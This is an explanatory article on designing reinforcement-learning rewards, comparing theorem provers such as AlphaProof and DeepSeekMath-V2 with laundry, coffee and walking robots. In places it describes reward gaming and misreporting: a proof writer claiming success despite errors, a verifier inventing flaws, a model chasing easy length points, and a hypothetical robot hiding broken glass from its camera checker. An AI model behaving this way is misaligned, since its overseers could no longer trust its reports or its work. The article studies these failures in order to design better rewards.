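Suppose an owner compares two evenings that are identical except that one was five minutes faster, and she picks the faster one 73% of the time. Five minutes are then worth 1 point. Suppose that 88% of the time she also picks an evening with no damage over one that was five minutes faster but left a chipped plate. That percentage corresponds to a difference of 2 points, so avoiding the chip must be worth 3 points to outweigh the 1 point for speed by 2. One chipped plate therefore counts as much as 15 extra minutes. In practice, a program fits all the weights at once to many different comparisons.

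*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, but warns that it can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. A learned reward can also fail when somebody trains a new agent on it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney and three co-authors found that the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour it learned from can affect how severe these failures are. They recommend testing learned rewards by training new agents on them.

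A program can also infer weights from people's behaviour. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, gave a program 20 routes across a small grid. Half came from a simulated traveller who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The program estimated both travellers' weights and inferred that water was forbidden, without being told which traveller had made each route. But it marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither traveller had visited them. A household robot could similarly conclude that a cupboard is off limits because nobody opened it while the robot was watching.

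### Inverse reward design

In treating the written reward as evidence, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the training environment, by the standard of the reward she really had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes this intended reward as something the designer knows only implicitly. If $\tilde{r}$ is the written reward and $r^*$ the intended one, Bayes' rule gives

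$$P(r^* \mid \tilde{r}) \propto P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*)\, P(r^*).$$

The robot starts with a set of possible intended rewards and a probability for each, $P(r^*)$. It predicts how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the reward its designers wrote, then scores that behaviour under each possible intended reward. An intended reward becomes more likely if the behaviour scores well under it compared with the behaviour that other written rewards would have produced.

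Suppose the written reward gives one point per plate put away, and the training kitchen contained no candles. The robot can almost rule out that the designer wanted plates left on the table, because such a designer would hardly have written this reward. But it learns nothing about whether the designer minds candles being knocked over, because a designer who didn't mind and one who would deduct 10 points could both have written the same reward. If the training kitchen had been full of candles and the robot had kept knocking them over, the lack of a penalty would have been evidence that the designer didn't mind.

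The robot now enters a kitchen with a candle on the table. A short route would save time worth 0.5 points but would knock the candle over. If the robot gives the 10-point penalty a probability of 2%, the expected penalty is 0.2 points, so the short route is still worth taking on average, with a gain of 0.3. A risk-averse robot instead judges each route by the worst reward it considers plausible. If that reward includes the penalty, the short route scores −9.5, and the robot goes around the candle. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a risk-averse system can also ask the user about situations where it is very uncertain.

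Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the approach can reduce side effects and the exploitation of flawed rewards. Booth and colleagues' experiment supports the approach's main assumption, because many participants wrote rewards that were right for the easy layouts and wrong for the hard ones. However, 17% of the rewards were wrong even for the easy layouts, and a robot that relied on those would draw false conclusions. A risk-averse robot may also accomplish little in a home full of unfamiliar objects, and it can't take candles into account unless its possible rewards include them.

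Designers may find it easier to consider one environment at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), they write a separate reward for each environment, and a program combines these rewards into an estimate of what they want in every environment.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward. In 2023, a system called Eureka had a language model write rewards as computer code, trained a simulated robot on each, and gave the model the results so it could write better ones. Its creators called this human-level reward design.

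Several successors have changed how the search works. REvolve adds human feedback to an evolutionary search, RF-Agent explores a branching tree of possible rewards, and R* evolves a reward's structure and optimises its parameters. *ROOT* (2026), which looks for rewards that produce behaviours a user specifies, cites all three. Automated searches for rewards are older than these systems, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites one from 2019.

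A search of this kind still needs a way to decide which candidate is best. For a simulated robot learning to walk, distance travelled might be enough. For a kitchen robot, someone has to decide how a quick evening with a broken glass compares with a slow one without, which means choosing weights again so that the program can score the results.

Automation could also make overfitting worse. Booth and colleagues' participants tried about four rewards each, whereas a program can try thousands on the same algorithm. Automated methods usually fix the reward first and then tune everything else, so Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the algorithm's settings together.

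### When training doesn't follow the weights

Even a carefully chosen weight may have little effect on what a system learns. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in language models trained with GRPO, a widely used method. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's rewards are added up. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the totals are. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

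Suppose there are two aims, each worth one point, and the model writes two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because the difference between the totals doubles but so does the spread it is divided by. Training therefore encourages an answer that meets both aims just as strongly as it would encourage an answer that meets only one.

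The same division can cancel a weight completely. If both answers are wrong and only one is short, the short answer's advantage is 0.71 whether the designer gives length a weight of 1 or 0.25.

GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each aim separately and then adds the results:

$$A = w_1\,\frac{r_1 - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_2 - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}.$$

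Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are an answer's rewards for the two aims, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights, and the means and standard deviations come from the group. An answer that beats the other on both aims now has an advantage of 1.41, while one that beats it on a single aim has 0.71. A further step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow as the designer adds aims.

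Separate normalisation doesn't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, two of which meet only the first aim while the third meets only the second. They say GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights, each answer's two normalised rewards cancel and every advantage is zero.

The weights also do not fix how much one reward counts relative to another, because that depends on how many answers in the group earn each reward. Suppose 1 answer in a group of 16 is correct and 8 are short. With equal weights, being correct changes the advantage by 4 and being short changes it by about 1.9. If 8 were correct and 1 were short, the two figures would swap.

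Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying short is much easier than being correct, and a small model learned to collect nearly all the length points within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. The researchers then lowered the weight on length for a larger model. The share of answers over the limit on AIME, the school mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

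A *conditional reward* worked better. The model earned the length point only if its answer was also correct:

| Answer | Separate points, equal weights | Separate points, length at 0.5 | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

When correctness and brevity earn separate points with equal weights, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. Under the conditional reward, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, regardless of the weight on length.

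With GDPO, the conditional reward raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before this training, the model had scored 55.4% and gone over the limit 85.6% of the time. With GRPO, the conditional reward gave 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of answers over the limit. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain of 4.6 points is between one and two problems, and accuracy on the other four test sets changed by less than 2 points. Perhaps more usefully for setting weights, once the length point was conditional, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of long answers, as a designer would expect.

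### Weights that change during training

*APEX* (2026) instead adjusts the weights during training. The researchers trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on four scores: legible text, human preference, freedom from distortion, and beauty. With equal fixed weights, the text scores dominated the total because they varied much more from image to image than the other scores did. The researchers call this *variance hijacking*. Text accuracy levelled off at about 0.88, but the other scores still improved little.

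APEX normalises each score separately, as GDPO does, and then recalculates the weights. It gives an aim more weight if changing the network would strongly affect that aim's score and if the score is far below an estimated maximum. It gives an aim less weight if improving it would harm the other aims. At the default setting, no weight can be more than about 7.4 times another.

| | Text accuracy | Human preference | Freedom from distortion | Beauty |
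|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

APEX did worse on text, so neither method dominates the other, although the researchers describe this result as Pareto dominance. They also report that APEX scored 10.9 times higher on a measure that multiplies the four improvements together, which favours balanced gains. The results come from one training run on one model, and the researchers compared APEX with equal weights, not tuned ones.

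The APEX formula also doesn't account for how much a designer cares about each aim. It gives more weight to beauty when beauty is lagging, even if she is making road signs and mainly needs the words to be legible.

### Choosing among policies by their behaviour

Designers can avoid fixing the weights in advance by training a set of Pareto-optimal policies with different trade-offs and choosing one afterwards, usually by comparing scores. However, *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) shows that two policies with almost the same scores can behave very differently.

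Their simplest example is a submarine that collects treasure and gets one score for the treasure's value and another for speed. Treasure lies on both sides of its starting point, so a policy that always goes left can score almost the same as one that always goes right. If the waters on the left belonged to a hostile country, the direction would matter a great deal, but the scores wouldn't show it.

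To find such cases, the researchers record 50 runs of each policy. A neural network summarises the movements in each run as three numbers, and averaging these across runs gives each policy a position on a map of behaviour. The researchers then check whether policies with similar scores are also close together on the map. Two measures of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, were about 0.5 for the submarine and close to 1 in a version where the treasures lay along a smooth curve.

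Overall agreement can be high despite individual exceptions. For a simulated one-legged robot with 160 policies, both measures were about 0.95, but when the researchers plotted neighbouring policies in pairs, some pairs had similar scores and very different behaviour. One policy lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while its neighbour stayed more upright and moved smoothly. For a simulated running robot with 80 policies, the differences in the pair they examined were hard to see on video.

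The method depends on how well the network summarises behaviour, and the researchers tuned its settings by hand. It also can't identify which differences matter to the people affected. Two kitchen policies might both take 20 minutes and break nothing, but one carries the knives past a toddler's chair. The method could flag that pair for the designer, who would then have to watch the recordings and decide whether to add knife handling to the reward.

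## Rewards for research mathematics and for household robots

Published rewards show which aims developers include in each field and how they weight them. Some rewards for mathematics consist of a single test of the finished work, while a reward for walking can have 16 terms.

### Rewarding the final answer

The simplest reward in mathematics gives 1 if the model's final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that this was enough for leading models to master competitions that mainly grade the final answer, such as AIME. But bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept incorrect proofs as valid. The reward also does not work for theorem proving, because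 the statement is given at the start and there is no final answer to check.

Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, check some of the working as well. Their model receives a problem already divided into subproblems, writes a short Python function for each, and then states its answer. The reward is

$$R = M\,[\,0.10 + 0.15S + g\,(0.50E + 0.75U + 0.50P + 0.05D) + 1.50Y + 0.75B\,].$$

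$M$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 if it does not. The next five scores range from 0 to 1. $S$ measures whether the functions have the right inputs and outputs, $E$ whether they run, $U$ whether they give the right results on particular test cases, $P$ whether they satisfy general rules, and $D$ whether the parts fit together as planned. $Y$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, and $B$ is 1 if the program's output matches the model's reported answer. The factor $g$ is 1 when the answer is correct and 0.25 when it is wrong.

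Liu and Xie chose these weights so that a well-formatted correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.25 for format and function signatures, 0.45 for the code (a quarter of 1.80), and 0.75 for agreement, for a total of 1.45. A well-formatted correct answer earns at least 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60, even if all its code fails. Without the factor $g$, a wrong answer could earn 2.80. If $g$ were one third for wrong answers, a wrong answer could still tie at 1.60. A correct answer in the wrong format scores zero, so the guarantee does not cover it.

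Wrong answers keep some credit so that training can still distinguish between attempts when all of them fail. But the fact that code runs is weak evidence that its answer is correct. Liu and Xie constructed an example of a program that calculates the probability that two expressions have no common factor. The program treats odd and even numbers alike, runs without errors and outputs 6/7, the same answer as the written solution. The correct answer is 265/357, and a test on even numbers reveals the mistake.

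Reinforcement learning with this reward raised accuracy on 400 problems from 43.25% to 67.50%, and the share of solutions that passed every required check from 32.25% to 52.25%. Liu and Xie did not compare different sets of weights, so their results do not show whether the ordering caused the gain. They also warn that the ordering applies to the total reward and may not hold after normalisation, a problem that *GDPO* examined in a different form. Because $Y$ requires a known answer, this reward does not work for open problems.

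### Rewarding a formally checked proof

Lean can check a proof without a reference proof to compare it with. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual reward in theorem proving as a yes-or-no signal on the completed proof. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, the model writes a whole proof and receives its success reward only if Lean accepts all of it.

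*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind agent that sees the current state of a proof and chooses a *tactic*, a small program that advances the proof by one logical step. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, and the episode ends when it finds a proof or runs out of time. A proof of 12 tactics therefore returns −12 and one of 30 returns −30, so training favours short proofs.

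Many proofs split into separate goals that must all be met. AlphaProof's return for such a split measures the longest branch, not the total length. Suppose each tactic has a reward of −1, and one goal takes 3 more tactics while another takes 10. AlphaProof uses the lower of the two returns, −10, instead of their sum, −13. Shortening the easier branch from 3 tactics to 1 would therefore not change the return.

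Because Lean checks the proofs, AlphaProof could practise on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about 1 million ordinary problems. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. The main training used about as much computation as 4,000 AI chips running for 20 days. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it achieved a score equivalent to a silver medal, although AlphaProof needed several days of computation.

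### Rewarding a proof graded by a model

Lean cannot check proofs written in prose, so Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to grade such proofs and another to write them. The grader, or verifier, gives a score of 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

They then found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to claim success, even when the separate verifier could easily find errors. They therefore made the writer grade its own proof and rewarded it for doing so accurately:

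$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ checks the format. $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, also written $s$, and $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is a score for the quality of the written self-assessment. If that quality score is 1 and the format is right, the rewards are:

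| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer with a worthless proof gains 0.24 by admitting it, but a correct proof earns more than any admission, so the best strategy is to find and fix the errors before answering.

The formula gives the writer no incentive to express uncertainty. Suppose the writer estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Leaving $R_{\text{meta}}$ aside, claiming a score of 1 earns 0.6 on average for accuracy, while claiming 0.5 earns 0.5, so the writer should claim 1. The squared penalty in *Beyond Binary Rewards* would instead favour stating a confidence of 60%.

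Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier to match scores given by mathematical experts. But a score, like a final answer, can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, and the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The increase in quality may partly reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

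For its hardest tests, the system started with 64 candidate proofs per problem and graded each one 64 times. It revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and received partial credit on another. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

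In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade proofs with only a verdict of correct or incorrect. The best grader was right on 82.4% of 238 proofs, compared with 59% for calling every proof correct. With two possible verdicts, even a random grader earns the reward half the time, so training can reinforce nonsense that happens to end in the right verdict. The graders began to repeat phrases and conclude abruptly, and severe collapse often followed within 5 to 10 training steps. The researchers added a model that withholds the reward when the reasoning has such faults.

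A grader that misjudges one proof in six can still help choose between finished attempts. It is riskier as a training reward, because the prover may learn to write the kind of proof that the grader wrongly accepts.

### What the mathematics rewards omit

None of these rewards depends on whether a theorem is new or interesting. AlphaProof even trained on bad translations of problems, because a formal statement that misrepresented the original was still a precise claim that it could try to prove or disprove.

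*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system called Gauss, which produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions. The mathematics had already won a Fields Medal. The formal version makes the result more certain, but a reward based only on whether Lean accepts the proof would score the formalization and the original discovery equally.

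The omission matters little when a mathematician chooses the problem, because she has already judged it interesting. It matters much more if the system chooses its own problems, because it can earn the reward more reliably by proving trivial theorems. AlphaProof's bias toward short proofs may also conflict with what mathematicians want, since they often want a proof to explain why a theorem is true. A thirty-step proof that does this may be more useful to them than a twelve-step proof that only establishes the result.

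It would be difficult to add a term for how interesting a theorem is. Mathematicians disagree about this, and they may take decades to discover that a theorem is useful.

### A reward for laundry and coffee

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained a model called $\pi^*_{0.6}$ that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of two robot arms. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, use one formula for all its tasks:

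$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on the last step, if the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{on the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{on every other step.} \end{cases}$$

The arms receive 50 commands a second. If each command counts as a step, the robot loses about 5,000 points for folding a shirt in 100 seconds and about 7,500 for folding it in 150. $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant that sets how much reliability counts relative to speed. If it were 50,000, for example, avoiding a 1% risk of failure would be worth 500 extra steps, or 10 seconds.

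People define what counts as success in the formula. Human raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, and the researchers combine their judgments into one label. Making a double espresso counts as a success only if the robot finishes within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee.

One label at the end of an attempt gives little information about which of several thousand commands helped. The researchers trained a second network, the *value function*, to predict how many steps remain before success. Suppose it predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has moved 100 steps closer to success in 50 steps, so those actions have an advantage of 50. If the shirt slips and the prediction instead rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". The model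 learns from both, and the researchers then ask it for positive actions.

People can also take over when the robot makes a mistake. Their actions always get the label "positive", whatever the value function predicts, so the label doesn't depend on the reward. This is sensible if the experts' corrections are always good, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections vary in quality and that taking over does little to improve subtle aspects of behaviour such as overall speed.

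The tests covered T-shirts and shorts, a wider range of laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. On the wider range of laundry and on espresso, the version that had practised on the robots had more than twice as many successes per hour as one that had learned from demonstrations but had not practised, and roughly half the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on everything except the wider range of laundry, where the researchers tested button-up shirts. In a separate test, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

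The robot also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Training still relied on people to label the outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene between attempts. The reward has no term for noise, energy use or wear on the clothes, so stretching a jumper does not lower the reward unless a rater marks the attempt down.

*Z-1* (2026), from the Zioneer Robot Team, counts time differently, in simulated kitchen tasks such as opening drawers and using a microwave. A success scores lower the longer it takes, while a failure scores the same whenever it happens. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the slowest gets an advantage of zero instead of a negative value. The researchers chose this rule because treating a slow success as a mistake could make the robot put speed ahead of finishing. The whole method raised the average success rate on 24 tasks by 13.2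 percentage points, to 80.6%. It also changed how the robot practised, so the time rule accounts for at most part of that gain.

### A reward for walking

Rewards for walking usually specify the movement in much more detail. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 16 terms for a small humanoid:

| Term | Weight | What it discourages |
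|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | 2.0 | Moving at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction |
| Angular velocity | 1.0 | Turning too fast or too slowly |
| Gait | 0.75 | Moving the feet out of rhythm |
| Foot clearance | 1.0 | Dragging the feet |
| Action smoothness | −0.15 | Abrupt changes between commands |
| Action rate | −0.125 | Large commands |
| Base motion | −2.0 | Rocking the body |
| Base orientation | −5.0 | Leaning |
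| Foot orientation | −5.0 | Tilting the soles |
| Foot slippage | −2.0 | Sliding a foot that is on the ground |
| Joint torque | −0.002 | Straining the motors |
| Joint velocity | −0.002 | Moving the joints too fast |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000025 | Jerking the joints |
| Joint deviation | −0.125 | Odd postures |
| Joint position limit | −10.0 | Forcing a joint past its range |
| Termination | −10.0 | Falls and other contact by the arms, body or head |

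Only the two velocity terms measure whether the robot goes where its operator wants, while the other 14 concern how it moves. The weight on joint acceleration is tiny partly because accelerations can be very large numbers in the units used.

Designers of similar rewards often state which behaviour they want to prevent. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) rewards time with a foot in the air so that a humanoid steps instead of shuffling, and penalises an overly wide stance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises landings only when the force on a foot exceeds 1,100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 112-kilogram person, so this term does not penalise normal steps.

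The weights do not carry over easily from one robot body to another. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses many of the same terms for a four-legged robot, but it gives gait a weight of 10 and linear velocity a weight of 5. In the small humanoid, gait has less than half the weight of linear velocity.

Some of this complexity may be unnecessary. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) says that humanoid rewards often have 20 or more terms. The researchers added a term only when they needed it and tried to use nearly the same terms for different robots. Having fewer terms also made tuning faster.

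A household robot has to handle objects as well as walk. For a humanoid that moves objects, *OIL* (2026) adds reward terms for the positions of the hands and the object, touching the object with the correct hand, and avoiding unwanted contact. These terms measure whether the object ended up where its owner wanted it only if the designer has included that place in the movement the robot copies.

### How well models judge robots

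Learned reward models could replace the human raters. These models use a video of the robot to estimate whether it has carried out an instruction, or how far it has got. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks.

The best evaluators were fairly good at comparing finished attempts. Three of them gave the most complete attempt the highest final score in at least three quarters of cases. Choosing at random would have picked the most complete attempt less than half the time.

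They were much worse at detecting setbacks during an attempt. When GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, was shown a video's frames in order, it caught 24% of the setbacks, and 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. When it compared two frames at a time, it caught 36%, but only a third of its reports were correct. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked the shelf over. Of the nine evaluators whose scores were plotted, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended up giving a higher score than before.

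Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect because it looks like progress. No specialised evaluator caught more than half of these errors. None of the evaluators could report an inadequate camera view, although more than a third of the single-camera views did not show enough to judge the task fully. A robot in a kitchen would often block the camera with its own arm.

Simpler tests can make a reward model look much better. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) give a pretrained video model a statement that the robot has completed its task, and use the probability that the model answers "True" as the reward. On 497 successful attempts, the agreement between these scores and the order of the frames was 0.942, where 1 is perfect. But a score that simply rose with time would also do well on that test, since later frames of a successful attempt usually show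 more progress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and show that their scores change with the instruction. On Liang and colleagues' videos, which include natural failures, the same method chose the most complete attempt less often than chance.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, tried to supply better training data. They collected 3,156 attempts at handling parcels and medicine bottles, and marked the frames in which the robot made an error. The progress score they train on falls during an error and rises again during recovery, whereas a score based on elapsed time would keep rising. Every attempt eventually succeeds, however, so the collection has no examples of mistakes the robot never corrected.

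For now, learned judges seem better suited to sorting finished attempts than to rewarding every movement. Liang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a robot against a fixed learned reward could increase both its success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

### The two kinds of task compared

| | Research theorem prover | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | The problem and the current state of the proof, as text | Camera images and its own joints; much of the room may be hidden |
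| Time per decision | No fixed limit; AlphaProof's search ranged from 2 minutes to 12 hours of one chip's time per problem, before any extra training | 20 milliseconds between commands in $\pi^*_{0.6}$ |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Computation | Time, somebody's help and sometimes damage or injury |
| Reversibility | Easy to discard, unless others have built on a false proof | Often irreversible |
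| Checking | Automatic and strict in Lean; slower and less reliable for prose | People, or models that miss many errors |
| Terms in the reward | 1 in AlphaProof, 8 in Liu and Xie | 2 in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, 16 for the small humanoid |

AlphaProof and $\pi^*_{0.6}$ have almost the same reward formula, with a penalty of 1 for each step until success, so the number of terms does not separate research mathematics from household robots. The similarity is mostly in form, because Lean checks whether AlphaProof has succeeded, while human raters judge whether the robot has. The robot also receives a large penalty for failing.

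$\pi^*_{0.6}$ probably needs so few reward terms because it had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots before it practised these tasks. People guiding a robot arm usually avoid hitting the table, so the model starts with the kind of controlled movement that a walking robot trained from scratch would need many separate penalties to learn.

### A robot with the prover's reward

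A kitchen robot trained the way *Leanabell-Prover* was would receive a reward of 1 if a checker approved the kitchen at the end of the evening, and 0 otherwise.

If the robot starts without demonstrations, it will hardly ever earn the reward. If one random attempt in a thousand succeeded and each attempt took ten minutes, the first success would take, on average, about a week of continuous work. Someone would have to reset the kitchen about a thousand times and replace whatever the robot broke.

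Once the robot can succeed, it gets the same reward however it does so. It can take all evening, run the tap the whole time, drag its feet across the floor, or swing a pan past a child's head before hanging it on its hook. Training neither favours nor discourages these habits.

A worse problem is that the robot may be able to hide a mess from the checker. If the checker is a camera, broken glass behind the kettle looks the same as no broken glass. Hiding the glass might be quicker and more reliable than clearing it up, so training could favour that. A prover can't hide a faulty step from Lean, because Lean checks every step of the proof.

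The designer could also require that every glass be intact and the floor unscratched when the task ends. This would cover harm that leaves a visible trace. A loud noise or a near miss with a child leaves no trace, so the designer would need to base rewards on what happens during the task, or at least keep a record of it.

### A prover with the robot's reward

Now suppose a prover earns 100 points for a proof but pays 1 point for each hour of work and 5 for each failed attempt. Each attempt takes an hour, and the prover may decline a problem and score zero. If $p$ is its chance of success, an attempt is worth making when

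$$100p - 5(1 - p) - 1 > 0, \qquad \text{so } p > 0.057.$$

An exercise that the prover solves 90% of the time is worth 88.5 points on average. An open problem with a 1% chance is worth −4.95, so a prover that could choose its own problems would do better to decline it and stay with the exercises. To make a one-in-a-thousand chance worth taking, the designer would have to offer about 6,000 points.

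Removing the option to decline helps only partly, because a time penalty can still lead the prover to give up early on hard problems, as length penalties can with reasoning models. A fixed penalty for failure does less harm when there is no time penalty and no option to decline. Success and failure are then the only two outcomes, and GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels the size of the penalty.

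AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic mostly avoids this difficulty. The agent cannot end an episode by giving up, and its return depends on the length of the proof it finds, not on the hours spent searching. Hubert and colleagues could therefore let it work on a single problem for days while still favouring short proofs.

A time penalty could still be right if it matched the real cost of computation. The extra penalty for failure is harder to justify, because a proof that Lean rejects does no harm beyond wasting computation. A failure penalty makes more sense for proofs in prose, where each false claim may take an expert days to refute. The designer should then penalise false claims of success, but not attempts that the prover reports as failed.

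The effect of the swap depends on how often attempts succeed and how much harm failures do, so it would differ for other robots and provers. A prover that fills in routine steps and succeeds 95% of the time could work well with a penalty for each second. Simulated robots can learn from success alone at little risk, because dropping a simulated cup does no damage. But rewarding only success gives them no incentive to handle the cup gently, so the designer has to add one before the robot works in a real kitchen.

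## Whether general-purpose models remove the need for separate rewards

By late 2026, general-purpose language models write software and solve research-level mathematics, and developers build robot controllers on similar models. If one network can do all of this, perhaps one objective is enough. The lamp example does not rule this out, because a model that receives its task as an input can behave differently on the two kinds of night. Whether one objective is enough depends on how developers train these models. DeepSeek, which trained one model to grade proofs and another to write them, has published its training stages.

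### One objective for all text

Training begins with *next-token prediction*. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually appears at position $t$. This is the log loss that Ebtekar and colleagues used to compare predictors, applied to text. The formula is the same for a proof, a recipe and a computer program, so this really is one objective with fixed content.

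The objective used to pretrain general-purpose models rewards them for predicting text. A model gets the same credit for predicting a false step that an author wrote as for predicting a true one, and no amount of text about kitchens can establish whether a particular family wants its jigsaw put away. Designers also decide how much each subject counts when they choose the training text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens in which mathematics and programming are core components and scientific papers have priority among the long documents.

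The V4 models' loss also includes a term for predicting further ahead than the next token, weighted 0.3 for most of the training and 0.1 near the end. Another term, weighted 0.0001, discourages a model from overusing a few parts of its network on any one text. These terms help the network learn and run efficiently, so they are a weak argument against a single objective, and the later stages of training are a stronger one.

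### Separate rewards in later training

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes specialist models for six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. An agent here is a model that uses tools over many steps. DeepSeek also trained models for writing and question answering. It started all the specialists from the same pretrained network, then trained each one separately with reinforcement learning.

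| Stage | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction, with small extra terms |
| Specialists | Reinforcement learning in each domain | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with rewards for each domain |
| Merging | One model learns from text the specialists write | One model learns to match the probabilities of more than ten specialists |
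| Final stage | Reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks | None; the merging stage replaces it |

In V3.2's final stage, reasoning and agent tasks used rewards for the outcome and for keeping to one language, and a penalty for length. For general tasks, another model judged each answer against criteria specific to that prompt.

Some of the outcome rewards were specific to a single task. DeepSeek had a model generate 4,417 tasks in 1,827 artificial environments, and programs to check the results. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total. A program that checks this itinerary can't check a proof, so applying the single rule "reward the model when the checker accepts" takes thousands of different checkers.

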